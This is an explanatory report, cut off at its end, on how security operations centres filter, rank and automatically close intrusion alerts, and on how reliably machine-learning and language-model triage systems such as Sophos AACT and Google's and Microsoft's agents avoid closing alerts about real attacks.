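# Suppressed alerts in security operations centres: whether analysts can verify why a machine closed or hid an intrusion alert

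## How does an alert reach an analyst, and where can it disappear?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Its analysts work from alerts, which are messages from detection tools that some activity may be an attack. Most alerts concern harmless activity, and many SOCs receive more of them than their analysts can read. Software therefore ranks alerts, groups them, hides some and closes others before a person looks. This saves a great deal of work, but it can also keep analysts from ever seeing an alert about a real attack. An alert is suppressed if software filtered it out, ranked it too low for anyone to read, or closed it without a person's review.

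*SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), a yearly study by a security training institute, found that the typical SOC has ten full-time staff and that 79% of SOCs run around the clock. Many SOCs divide their analysts into tiers. Tier 1 does triage, the first decision on whether to investigate, escalate or close an alert. Tier 2 investigates the alerts that tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 takes the hardest cases and hunts for intruders that no tool has flagged. Engineers write and maintain the detection rules. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that some organisations outsource tier 1 to a firm that escalates alerts to their own staff.

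### One login, from log record to decision

Suppose an employee's account signs in from Leeds at 9:00 and from Singapore at 9:40. The service that checks passwords logs the time, account, network address and application for each sign-in, but there is no alert yet.

A detection tool then reads the log. Rule-based detection applies a condition that a person wrote, such as two successful sign-ins from places too far apart to travel between in the time. Learned detection uses machine learning to model normal activity and flags departures from it. The "impossible travel" detector in Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps uses learned detection. It spends seven days learning a new user's pattern, then looks for pairs of sign-ins that are both impossible and unusual enough to suggest a stolen account. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell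 Me What Else You Have* and found that the two methods are used together. Rules cover most behaviour that defenders have seen before, and machine learning covers the smaller, unfamiliar remainder.

The detection tool sends the alert to the SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers logs and alerts from across the organisation. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which firewalls, servers and other log sources feed the SIEM, the SIEM applies its own rules, and analysts work through the results with playbooks (written instructions for handling each kind of alarm). Not every alert reaches the SIEM. The research firm Omdia found, in the survey behind Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026), that only about 59% of security tools send their data to the SIEM and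 that analysts switch between 10.9 consoles on average. The Singapore alert could therefore sit in a console that nobody has open.

If the alert arrives, it joins a queue. A tier 1 analyst opens it and might check whether the employee is travelling, whether the address belongs to a company network, and what the account did next. The alert may come with an explanation of why the tool raised it or scored it as it did. For a rule, that can be the condition that matched; for a learned detector, it can be a list of the features that raised the score, or a few sentences from a language model. The practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues used explanations to judge whether the model was right and to understand what an attacker was doing. Both uses depend on the analyst seeing the alert, and although software can also store a reason for a suppressed alert, somebody has to open it.

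An alert can also be ignored after it reaches an analyst. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, in which a newly installed tool detected the attackers' malware. Analysts in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where the SOC ignored it. This was a failure of human judgement rather than suppression, because people saw the alert.

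### Where the alert can vanish

The Singapore alert can disappear at five points before an analyst sees it. Microsoft's products are the example here because the company's public documentation covers all five. Other vendors' tools differ in detail.

The earliest place an alert can disappear is a tuning exception, an instruction to ignore certain accounts, addresses or programs because they keep causing false positives, or alerts about harmless activity. Microsoft's guide for Sentinel, its SIEM, describes two ways to make one. An engineer can add a line to the detection rule so that it skips sign-ins from listed addresses and raises no alert for them. The sign-in record stays in the log, and the exception stays in the text of the rule or in a separate list that the rule uses. To find the missing alert, someone must read the exception, doubt it and search the raw log. The other way is an automation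 rule, which analysts often write themselves. The SIEM still creates an incident, but the automation rule closes it at once with a recorded reason and a comment, which anyone who can view closed incidents can read. The automation rule expires after 24 hours by default, whereas the line in the detection rule stays until somebody removes it.

Exceptions can also be side effects of other settings. When an administrator registers the addresses of the company's VPN (an encrypted relay that masks a user's real location), Microsoft's software automatically excludes those addresses from impossible-travel detection. The exclusion also covers an intruder who connects through that VPN with a stolen password.

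A tool also raises no alert when activity falls below its score threshold, the minimum level of suspicion required. Administrators set this threshold for the impossible-travel detector with a sensitivity slider. According to Microsoft, the high setting applies only system-wide suppressions. The medium setting adds suppressions specific to the user, such as ignoring a place from which that user often signs in, and the low setting adds those for the whole organisation. Sign-ins that raise no alert remain in the activity log, where a person could find them by searching. A similar cut-off applies between products. By default, Microsoft passes on to the SOC only the sign-in risk alerts it considers most relevant, and an administrator has to switch on the rest.

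Microsoft has also created a category between log line and alert, the "behavior", and gives impossible travel as an example. A behavior raises no alert of its own, but a threat hunter can query it, and the software attaches it to an incident when the two seem related, for instance when a risky account goes on to create a new administrator. Microsoft reports that VPN suppression, the removal of failed sign-ins and other changes cut false positives by almost 75%. That figure does not measure how many genuine intrusions the changes also hid.

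Merging keeps the alert but groups it with others in a single incident. Microsoft's combined detection platform, Defender XDR, merges related alerts so that analysts can see the whole attack. The Singapore login might become the fourth alert in an incident that opens with a harmless-looking software warning. If an analyst dismisses the incident because the first alert looks harmless, the login alert is dismissed too. The record is complete in this case, and anyone who opens the incident and reads down the list will find the login.

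An alert can also be hidden because it ranks low in the list, without any decision about it. By default the same product lists new and in-progress alerts from the last 30 days, most recent first. On a busy day, newer alerts push the Singapore alert down the list, and after 30 days it leaves the default view. Its status doesn't change, and any analyst who widens the filter can still see it, but no rule or verdict distinguishes it from the thousands of others that nobody opened.

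The last stage is automatic closure, in which a rule or a triage model (a machine-learning system that scores, ranks or closes alerts) gives an alert a benign verdict, meaning that it does not concern an attack, and closes it. In Defender for Endpoint, which protects laptops and servers, a setting determines whether the alert is resolved or hidden. According to Microsoft, an automatically resolved alert stays in the resolved section of the queue and on the device's timeline. A hidden alert disappears from the dashboard and the device's list of alerts, and the software does not send it to other systems, so an analyst at the SIEM would have no sign of it. The remaining trace is the suppression rule, which appears with its name and comment on a settings page. Microsoft's *Manage alert suppression* explains that a person who edits the rule there can also release alerts it has already suppressed.

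The rule may come from a vendor rather than the SOC. Microsoft's *New Built-in Alert Tuning Rules optimize your incident and alert queues* (2026), a notice to customers, lists twelve kinds of low-severity email alert that built-in rules would handle from February 2026 unless the customer opted out. One is "Email reported by user as malware or phish", although user reports are among the triggers that SOCs rely on most. In Crowley's survey, 77% of respondents said that such reports set off a response. For selected alerts, the software runs an automated investigation and returns the alert to the queue if it finds cause. A second Microsoft notice (2026) added six built-in rules for endpoint alerts, some of which resolve an alert while others turn it into a behavior record. Administrators who know about these rules can inspect and disable all of them.

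Suppression differs from a missed detection, which is an attack for which no tool raised any signal. Crowley notes that skilled attackers often work quietly enough to trigger nothing, so there is no alert to recover or verdict to explain. The remedy is to write a new detection or hunt through the logs. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) summarises a 2026 survey for the vendor Prophet Security, in which 38% of respondents said that a hunt had found malicious activity their tools had missed. An exception inside a detection rule is harder to classify, because it also leaves no alert. Analysts can test for suppression by running the rule again without the exception. If the rule then flags the Singapore login, the exception suppressed it.

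### How many alerts nobody reads

Most public figures on alert volume come from surveys paid for by security vendors, which usually sell a remedy. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a Ponemon Institute survey commissioned by Crogl, which sells an AI platform for SOCs. The survey covered 649 practitioners in North America, according to CIO Dive. TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026) reports figures from Vectra AI, which sells attack detection.

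| Sponsor | Respondents | Alerts a day | Share not investigated | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crogl | 649 | 4,330 (average) | 63% | TechSpective |
| Vectra AI | 1,450 | 2,992 (average) | 63% ("unaddressed") | TechIntelPro |
| Microsoft | 300 | not given | 42% | Microsoft |
| Prophet Security | 250 | about 100 (median), near 1,000 (mean) | 28% (average) | Kohgadai |

Reported daily volumes differ partly because of the choice of average. A few very large organisations pull Prophet's mean to ten times its median, so a headline figure of thousands of alerts a day describes big firms better than ordinary ones. Respondents to the Crogl and Prophet surveys must also have counted different activities as investigation. In the Crogl survey, seven people handle 4,330 alerts a day and investigate 37% of them, or about 1,600. That leaves each person roughly two minutes per investigation in an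 eight-hour day, unless software does most of the investigating. Prophet's respondents put a thorough investigation at 75 minutes on average.

The trend is also unclear. Vectra's average fell from 3,832 the year before, and Prophet's uninvestigated share fell from the 40% that *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) gave for the previous survey. The respondents may have differed between years, and the Prophet figures are self-reported, as Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) points out. Forty percent of Prophet's respondents had also switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked people to investigate its alerts. Counts of unread alerts don't include the alerts a disabled rule would have raised.

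Two widely repeated figures, that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace with their alerts and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated, have even weaker support. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, attributes both to the SANS 2025 survey, but Crowley's published report of that survey contains neither. The paper's own calculation is correct: spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take 750 hours, or about 94 people working eight hours without a break.

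Taken together, the surveys make it likely that between a quarter and two-thirds of alerts go unread in the organisations that answered. They measure how many alerts are suppressed, but not how many of those concerned attacks. In Prophet's survey, 60% of respondents recalled at least one neglected alert that later proved serious.

### Why a dangerous filter can look excellent

A verdict on an alert has four possible outcomes. Suppose that 10,000 alerts arrive, of which 20 concern real attacks, and that a system closes 9,000 and leaves 1,000 for the analysts. Four of the real ones are among the 9,000. Treating "left for an analyst" as a malicious verdict, the outcomes are these:

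| | Closed as benign | Left for an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 4 false negatives | 16 true positives |
| Harmless activity | 8,996 true negatives | 984 false positives |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the system identifies, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false omission rate is the share of closed alerts that concern real attacks, here 4 of 9,000, or 0.04%. The system therefore misses one attack in five even though 99.96% of its closures are correct.

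The second number is so high because only 0.2% of all alerts concern real attacks (the base rate), so almost any closure is correct. If a system closed 9,000 alerts at random, it would leave only about 2 of the 20 attacks open, yet 99.8% of its closures would be correct. A system that closed all 20 attacks would still score 99.78%. The best and worst possible systems therefore differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point, a difference that a rounded figure on a dashboard would hide.

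The relation is simple enough to write down:

false omission rate = (1 − recall) × base rate ÷ share of alerts closed

In the example, that is 0.2 × 0.002 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.0004. If the base rate rises to 5%, so that 500 of the 10,000 alerts are real, and recall and the number of closures stay the same, the system closes 100 real attacks and 98.9% of its closures are correct. It still catches the same share of attacks, and the accuracy of its closures falls only because attacks are more common.

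Of the 1,000 alerts left to analysts in the table above, 984 are false positives, so their natural complaint is that the system closes too little. When Alahmadi and colleagues asked 20 practitioners whether their tools frequently raise false positives, 14 agreed and two disagreed. Asked whether the tools frequently fail to detect real events, five agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral. The sample is tiny, and the second question concerned missed detections more than suppressed alerts, but the uncertainty is what one would expect when analysts constantly see false positives and never see the events that were missed. In interviews with 21 practitioners, the same researchers found that many so-called false positives are "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it, such as an old system it cannot yet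 replace. These count as harmless activity in the table, though an analyst needs local knowledge to tell them from an attack.

Recall is hard to measure in practice. The example assumes we know that 20 alerts are real, but a working SOC knows at most about the 16 that its analysts received and recognised. To find the other four, someone has to search the 9,000 closed alerts or wait for the attackers to reveal themselves.

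## How do machine-learning systems rank alerts and close them?

Systems often use the same score to rank alerts and to close them. A triage model scores each alert, the queue shows the highest scores first, and the system closes alerts that score below a cut-off. Some systems learn how to score alerts from analysts' decisions about earlier ones. Others add up weak signals about one user or device, usually with a fixed formula, though learned detectors may supply the signals. The newest systems give the alert to a language model, which gathers evidence and writes a verdict.

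### Learning from analysts' past decisions

Sophos, a British security company that monitors other organisations' networks, has described two systems that learn from its own analysts. Its research group, Sophos AI, presented one of them in 2021, a model that used more than 200 measured properties of each alert and learned from the labels analysts had given during investigations. It ranked alerts by how critical analysts would find them and dropped likely false positives. In a simulation on past alerts, it removed 39.7% of the false-positive incidents that analysts had resolved by hand. Sophos had not yet built the model into its analysts' daily work.

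Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe a later Sophos system that did go into service. A Sophos analyst who opens an alert either adds it to an investigation, which goes to the customer with advice on what to do, or closes it, which immediately labels it benign. AACT predicts which of the two the analyst would do, rather than directly predicting whether an attack is under way.

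Take the Singapore login again. AACT first assigns the alert to a category, based on the detection rule and the alert's title. Six months of Sophos data produced about 4,000 categories. It then looks up how analysts treated similar alerts. The central input is a simple fraction:

investigation rate = alerts in the category that analysts investigated ÷ alerts in the category that analysts resolved

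AACT calculates this for the last day, week and month, once for the employee's company and once for all customers. It calculates a similar rate for every user, device and address in the alert and keeps the highest. It also measures how long ago this kind of alert last appeared. Only a few inputs describe the alert itself, such as how many users and machines it names and how late in a typical attack the activity would come.

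These inputs go to a gradient-boosted classifier, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The classifier gives each alert a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below the threshold, AACT closes the alert before it reaches the queue. The rest go to analysts in order of score.

The model's main input, the investigation rate, is zero both for categories with no recent history at a company and for categories that analysts always dismiss. The model can still distinguish the two using other inputs, such as the rate across all customers and the time since the category last appeared.

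Turcotte and colleagues had 1.2 million alerts from six months for training and testing. They removed the 728,834 that AACT itself had closed, so that the model would not learn from its own output. Analysts had investigated 161,886 of the remaining 474,034. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flagged 78% of the investigated alerts, and 79% of the alerts it flagged had been investigated. Missing the other 22% would be too much for automatic closing, so the threshold has to be lower. One setting closed 34% of the alerts with a false negative rate of 1.5%.

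In live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61% of them, with a reported false negative rate of 1.36%. To estimate that rate, Sophos has analysts triage a sample of the alerts AACT would have closed, with every category represented. Few vendors publish such direct evidence about suppressed alerts. The percentage is harder to interpret, because Turcotte and colleagues use "false negative rate" for one minus recall in a separate test on public data, while a sample of closed alerts most directly yields the false omission rate, the share of closures that were wrong. If 1.36% is the false omission rate, about 26,000 of the 1.9 million closures were wrong. Turcotte and colleagues put the result at under one wrongly closed alert per customer per week.

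Most of these errors did no lasting harm, because the same intrusion raised other alerts that AACT passed on. In two cases, the intrusion raised no other alerts that AACT passed on, and Sophos traced both errors to alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

A mistake of that kind can lead to more like it. Suppose the impossible-travel rule fired 40 times at the employee's company last month, and analysts investigated two alerts and closed the other 38, an investigation rate of 5%. If eight of the closed alerts were really stolen accounts, the rate should have been 25%, but the data doesn't distinguish those eight from the other 30. The low rate makes the next impossible-travel alert more likely to fall below the threshold, where an analyst will see it only if it happens to be in the sample.

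Sophos uses the eight wrong closures as labels when it retrains the model, and AACT uses them as inputs whenever it scores a new alert. Turcotte and colleagues worry less about the labels, because customers report most mislabelled alerts and Sophos corrects them before the next training run. That safeguard only works for attacks the customer notices. The researchers propose giving more weight to experienced analysts and to categories that several analysts have dismissed independently, but had not yet built either into the system.

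The public-data test shows that past decisions account for much of AACT's performance. Turcotte and colleagues ran AACT on alerts from simulated company networks, where the true labels are known, and compared it with a baseline that used only the share of earlier alerts in the same category that had been labelled malicious. With both set to remove 95% of alerts, AACT missed 9.0% of the malicious ones and the baseline missed 12.4%. They also tested DeepCase, a neural network that groups similar sequences of alerts and leaves unfamiliar ones unscored. On average it left 8,558 of 127,152 test alerts unscored. Three-quarters of those were malicious, and a SOC that treated unscored alerts as low priority would have hidden them.

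Analysts can see an alert's AACT score, from 0 to 10, and the features that influenced it most. The published example explains an alert that scored 9.2 and was therefore shown to analysts.

A learned model is usually one filter among several. Sophos' *A needle in a stack of needles* (2026) follows two weeks of data from many customers through the whole pipeline:

| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
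| Logged events | 11.8 trillion |
| After detection rules and models | 2.6 billion alerts |
| After merging duplicates and related alerts | 251.4 million |
| After suppressing activity known to be harmless | 211 million |
| High and critical severity only | 138,917 |
| After the learned model closed alerts | 81,573 |

The model closed 57,344 alerts, or 41% of those it scored. Just before that step, a severity filter set aside nearly 211 million alerts, using a fixed grade that comes with each detector. Sophos keeps those alerts as context for the ones analysts read. In the case that gives the article its title, two alerts about possible password theft led an analyst to an infostealer, a program that steals passwords and other data. Two malware alerts from the same machine had low scores, probably because alerts of that kind are usually false, and became convincing only alongside the password-theft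 alerts.

Rapid7 (2025), another managed security provider, reports that its models triaged more than 8,000 benign alerts for one customer without human intervention. It also reports that its automated triage is 99.93% accurate. Closing every alert unread would be at least as accurate if no more than seven alerts in 10,000 were real.

Some systems rank alerts but never close them. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) describes the method Microsoft uses to order the incident queue in Defender. Across about 1,000 organisations, an average of 92.8% of the ten top-ranked incidents belonged near the top. After launch, analysts viewed alert details 17.5% more often than in queues sorted by severity. Both figures concern incidents that analysts were shown, so an attack ranked 300th would not affect either one.

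### Adding up weak signals about one user or device

Risk-based alerting collects signals for each user or device and raises an alert only when their combined risk passes a threshold. The method dates from 2018, and the SIEM vendor Splunk popularised it. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a PDF reader that crashes, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic. None of these deserves an analyst's time on its own, but together on one computer within one day they suggest malware that is sending data out. The method needs no training data, and anyone with the inputs can recalculate the combined risk.

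Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tests one version of that arithmetic on a simulated company. Each signal has a score *s* between 0 and 1, which the software converts into a weight *w*. When a signal arrives, the software updates the risk *r* of the user or device:

r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

The *r* on the right is the risk before the signal arrived. If *r* and *w* were the probabilities that two independent pieces of evidence each pointed to an attack, the result would be the probability that at least one of them did. Every signal raises the risk, which can never exceed 1.

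The weight is the score with a discount for common signals:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here *f* is the number of times a day that the signal's rule fires. A rule that fires ten times a day counts for half its score. The risk halves every six hours. The software raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7, provided that at least two signals contributed or one had a weight of 0.5.

Suppose the Singapore login sets off the impossible-travel rule with a score of 0.6. A few minutes later the account begins forwarding its mail to an outside address, which sets off another rule, also with a score of 0.6. Many of the company's staff travel, so the first rule fires 90 times a day, while the second fires once.

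| | Weight of the login | Weight of the forwarding | Combined risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the discount | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.57 | No alert |
| Without the discount | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.84 | Alert |

In the first row, the calculation is 1 − (1 − 0.06)(1 − 0.545) = 0.57. Because the result is below 0.7, the analyst sees no alert. The two signals may remain in a log, but the analyst has no closed alert to reopen or benign verdict to question.

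Even when the intruder does the same thing, the outcome depends heavily on other people's behaviour. If the impossible-travel rule had fired seven times a day instead of 90, the same two signals would have produced a risk of 0.71 and an alert. At eight firings a day, the risk would have been just under 0.70 and no alert would have appeared.

An intruder can also keep the total lower by waiting between steps. Even without the discount, if the forwarding began twelve hours after the login, the first signal's contribution would have decayed from 0.6 to 0.15, and the second signal would bring the total to only 0.66.

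The discount exists because common signals are mostly noise. In Canale's simulation, it cut false positives from 290 to 30 a day at the same recall. However, once harmless new programs were common, it also hid most attacks that used new malicious programs.

Uetz and colleagues separately tested the assumptions behind risk-based alerting on eight sets of labelled alerts. One set came from a company's live systems, where the researchers staged an attack, and seven came from test networks. They measured each ranking by AUROC, the probability that it places a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one. Random order scores 0.5. Ranking by severity averaged 0.72, ranking by how many different kinds of alert a device raised within an hour scored 0.87, and a weighted combination of five assumptions reached 0.92.

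Ranking alerts by rarity alone did worse than random order, averaging between 0.31 and 0.48 depending on the time window. One reason is that an attack can trigger many alerts. In one test set, 98% of the alerts came from the attack, so the rare ones were mostly harmless. That doesn't explain every result, though. With a one-day window, rarity scored 0.99 on a set where about 1% of alerts were real, but only 0.40 on one where 3% were. A SOC can't assume that frequent alerts are harmless without checking this against its own alerts.

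Every alert in these sets has a label, including the lowest-ranked ones, so the scores are relevant to suppressed alerts. Scores in live use would probably be lower, because the best results used alerts that came both before and after the one being ranked, and a system that scores each alert on arrival has only the earlier ones. When Uetz and colleagues allowed only earlier alerts, the average score for the two methods that count nearby alerts fell from 0.79 to 0.70.

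### Language-model agents that investigate

In this setting, an agent is a language model connected to tools such as a log search. It requests a search, reads the result and chooses the next step. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that works this way.

By default, the agent starts five minutes after the alert so that late log entries can arrive. It first examines the alert's own details and stops if they suggest low risk. Otherwise, it compares addresses and files with Google's records of known threats, looks up when they first and last appeared in the organisation, searches for related network traffic and reconstructs which program started which. It then looks for gaps in its findings, plans and runs further searches, and may repeat this several times. It outputs a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence level and a written summary. An investigation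 takes 60 seconds on average and at most 20 minutes.

The early exit saves time, but it leaves the least evidence for the alerts the agent dismissed fastest. Anyone who later doubted such a verdict would have to do most of the investigation themselves. Google Cloud also limits how many alerts the agent investigates, and alerts beyond the limit get no automatic analysis. The agent is already widely used. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* (2026) puts its total at more than five million alerts, by Google's count.

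*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several agents. One chooses which checklists apply to the alert, others query the organisation's systems, and a last one weighs the findings and writes a report. The checklist for impossible travel escalates two logins more than 500 miles apart if nobody could have made the journey in the time, so the Singapore login would reach an analyst. The system escalates an alert if any checklist calls for it. Otherwise, it files the alert as "non-actionable" under one of four headings. One of these, "undetermined", is for alerts with too little evidence, so the system groups alerts it could not resolve with harmless ones.

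On recorded SOC investigations, this design had an error rate of 14.2%, against 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. It took a median of 152 seconds per alert, while the single agent took 45. Wei and colleagues call the error rate a false-positive rate, but they define it over alerts that the system labelled non-actionable. Read literally, their definition would make it the share of dismissed alerts that deserved action.

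Expel, a managed security provider, makes its agent test the opposite conclusion before reaching a verdict. According to Expel's *New Ruxie AI power up meet RTA*, an agent that leans towards a benign verdict builds the strongest attack scenario it can and looks for positive proof that the activity was legitimate, which for the Singapore login might be a travel booking. A lack of warning signs is not enough. If certainty remains low, the agent marks the alert "unclear" and passes it to an analyst.

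Language-model agents can carry over analysts' past decisions, as AACT does. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, runs three agents in its own SOC. The first reads how analysts closed cases from the same detection rule over the past 30 days, and is told to treat the analysts' choices and notes as the truth. The second gathers evidence and reaches a verdict, and the third writes the summary. When the agents saw only the current alert and its related logs, their verdicts matched the analysts' closing reasons about 60% of the time. When they also had past cases, staff records and instructions for each rule, the match rate rose to 92%.

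Elastic's accuracy figure measures how often analysts agree with the agent. Analysts now see the agent's summary when they choose a closing reason, so part of the rise could come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as much as the evidence warrants. An analyst can also accept a verdict with one button, which fills in the closing notes and closes the case. Those notes then join the record that the first agent reads. If a hurried analyst accepts a wrong benign verdict, the agent could treat it as established fact a week later. AACT avoids the most direct version of this loop by leaving its own closures out of its training data. CrowdStrike's figure of over 98% accuracy for its triage agent also measures agreement with the company's own analysts.

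### What products close by default

An alert judged benign stays visible until a person or an automated process acts on that verdict, and vendors differ on which does so. Expel's agent never closes an alert. Splunk's agent never changes any field of an alert, and the analyst makes the final decision. According to Splunk's documentation for a later version, though, an administrator can set an automated playbook to run after the agent finishes. CrowdStrike's agent provides a verdict, a confidence score and a recommendation, and customers decide in their own playbooks which alerts to close.

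Google's agent similarly doesn't close alerts unless someone sets it up to do so. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* describes how a customer can connect a high-confidence false-positive verdict to a "close alert" step, which then runs automatically, and send less certain verdicts to an analyst.

Elastic has published conflicting accounts of whether automatic closing is on by default. According to the product's documentation, *Alert analysis workflow*, it is on for false positives with a confidence between 0.85 and 1. According to the 2026 launch announcement, *Journey to AlertZero*, it is off until the customer turns it on. In both cases, someone must attach the workflow to a detection rule before it runs automatically. A SOC that trusted the announcement could attach it just to get the written notes and find that it was also closing alerts.

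The confidence range is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a language model's stated confidence may not match how often it is right. The models that Canale fine-tuned gave a confidence of 0.9 for every alert because all their training examples had that value, and 0.9 would pass Elastic's minimum.

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent automates the most by default. After an administrator sets it up and chooses alert types, it runs on each new alert of those types, resolves the ones it classifies as false positives and leaves the true positives open for an analyst. It first covered phishing reports from users, and a preview in 2026 added some cloud and identity alerts, including password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. It does not cover impossible travel alerts, so it would not triage the one for the Singapore login.

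The agent does not examine alerts that a tuning rule has already resolved. Setting up the agent switches off the built-in rules for the alert types it supports, including the one for phishing reports. It leaves custom rules for the customer to switch off, and if one stays on, neither a person nor the agent reviews the alerts it closes.

Elastic's and Microsoft's agents leave a much fuller record than a system that hides an alert because its risk score stayed below a threshold. Elastic's workflow adds a note with the verdict, confidence and reasons, and by default links it to the agent's conversation. Microsoft's agent tags the incident, explains its verdict and logs the steps it took. An analyst who disagrees can change the classification, but can turn the correction into a lesson for future cases only for email alerts.

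## How often do these systems close alerts about real attacks?

A working SOC can't fully measure how often its own tools close alerts about real attacks, but researchers can measure this in tests where they create the attacks themselves. The most detailed such test is a simulation by Canale, in which language models closed every alert about 31% to 44% of the attacks that reached them. With fixed limits on what a model could close, the system missed no attacks in this way in three simulated runs and four in three more. Vendors report far smaller error rates from live use, but they usually measure how often analysts agree with the software.

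### A simulated company where every attack is known

Canale modelled the simulated company on Google's public descriptions of its own systems. The company has 200 staff with 343 computers, runs 23 internal services on 166 machines, and produces about 415,000 log events a day from 35 sources. The simulator adds 26 types of attack. For example, an intruder may take over an employee's laptop and work towards the main servers, an insider may misuse emergency access, or an unreviewed program may start running. The simulator also adds harmless activity that looks similar, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. Because it labels every event it creates, Canale could count the attacks that disappeared as well as those that stayed in the analysts' queue.

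The alerts came from the risk scoring described in the previous section. In a two-day run, 73 attacks began after a 12-hour learning period, and the scoring raised alerts for 39 of them. The other 34 were either suppressed or not detected, so they never reached the language model.

For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the events behind it, along with background such as the user's job, usual hours and on-call status. It returned a verdict (malicious, benign or needs review) and a confidence between 0 and 1. A benign verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert. Canale tested two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4.

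| Set-up | False positives a day | Attack alerts closed | Attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | none | none |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, with rare and severe signals bypassing it | 2.0 | 22 of 59 | 9 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |
| Flash-lite with limits on closing | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |

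Both models removed about 90% of the false positives, but recall over all 73 attacks fell from 53% to 30% with flash-lite and to 37% with Gemini 4.

The last two columns differ because one attack can raise several alerts. If the model closes one and another stays open, an analyst can still find the attack. Canale therefore counts an attack as lost only when it has no open alert left. This test is lenient because it assumes that an analyst who opens a remaining alert will recognise the attack.

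The published figures also give a false omission rate of 38%, since 27 of the 71 alerts that Gemini 4 closed concerned attacks. Those 27 are the 21 in the table and all six alerts whose attack evidence fell outside the 25 events the model received.

The rate is so high partly because 57% of the alerts in the simulation concerned attacks. In the earlier example, where 20 of the 10,000 alerts concerned real attacks, a model with the same error rates would close about 8,970 alerts and be wrong about eight of them, or 0.1%.

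Flash-lite's recall fell from 30% to 21% without the information about users and devices, and its false positives did not decrease. When flash-lite could run its own searches, its recall rose to 47%, but its false positives rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day.

Every event the models cited existed, so invented evidence did not cause the wrong closures. When the alert concerned a real attack, 56% of the events cited by flash-lite and 68% of those cited by Gemini 4 belonged to that attack. A reviewer who checked only whether the cited events existed would have approved all of the wrong closures.

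Canale also simulated what happens after triage. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 of the 73 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes, and did 76 reviews a day. A system that acted on the model's verdicts contained only 17 attacks, but it did so in a median of 8.9 minutes and needed only six reviews a day. Two of its 16 daily interventions affected harmless activity.

### Fixed limits on what the model may close

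The last row of the table shows the results when the model could close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. This limit reduced the number of attacks flash-lite missed from 17 to 11, but added 4.6 false positives a day.

Half of that limit depends on the model's stated confidence, which was a poor guide to whether the model was right. The Brier score measures how well stated probabilities match outcomes, and 0 is perfect. Flash-lite scored 0.25, the same score a model would get by answering 50% every time. Gemini 4 did somewhat better, at 0.18.

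Canale then built a full system around the model, with three further changes. Rare and severe signals went straight to analysts. Any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more also went to analysts, without a call to the model. The risk scoring passed part of each signal's weight to linked users, devices and services, so that one attack tended to raise several alerts.

In three simulated two-day runs with 209 attacks, this system raised alerts for 127. Analysts saw 102 of those whatever the model's verdict, so the model could wrongly close alerts for only the other 25. Gemini 4 hid none of those 25 attacks and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Flash-lite hid one and left 11.1 false positives a day.

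Gemini 4 still wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but every attack affected had another alert that stayed open. The main protection was having several alerts per attack. In one of the runs, Canale compared the linked scoring with the simpler scoring on the same model. Recall was 67% with the linked scoring and 37% without it, and false positives were equal.

Analysts have more work when an attack produces several alerts. With all alerts about one user or device within 24 hours grouped into a single file, analysts had to open 4.3 files for each detected attack, compared with 1.2 under ordinary tuned rules. In a real SOC, where attacks are much rarer, harmless activity would be spread across files in the same way, and Canale expects reviewing it to fill the analysts' day unless the software merges related alerts. But if the model then classified each merged incident as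 a whole, one error could close all of an attack's alerts.

Gemini 4 had lost no attacks before, but it lost four when Canale generated three new runs after fixing the design. Recall fell from 61% to 57%, and false positives stayed at 5.8 a day. The change in losses isn't surprising with so few exposed attacks. A model that lost one exposed attack in ten would still have about a 7% chance of losing none in 25.

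The limits also have no effect on attacks that never reach the model. In the first three runs, 82 of the 209 attacks never reached it.

### Attacks the system was not tuned for

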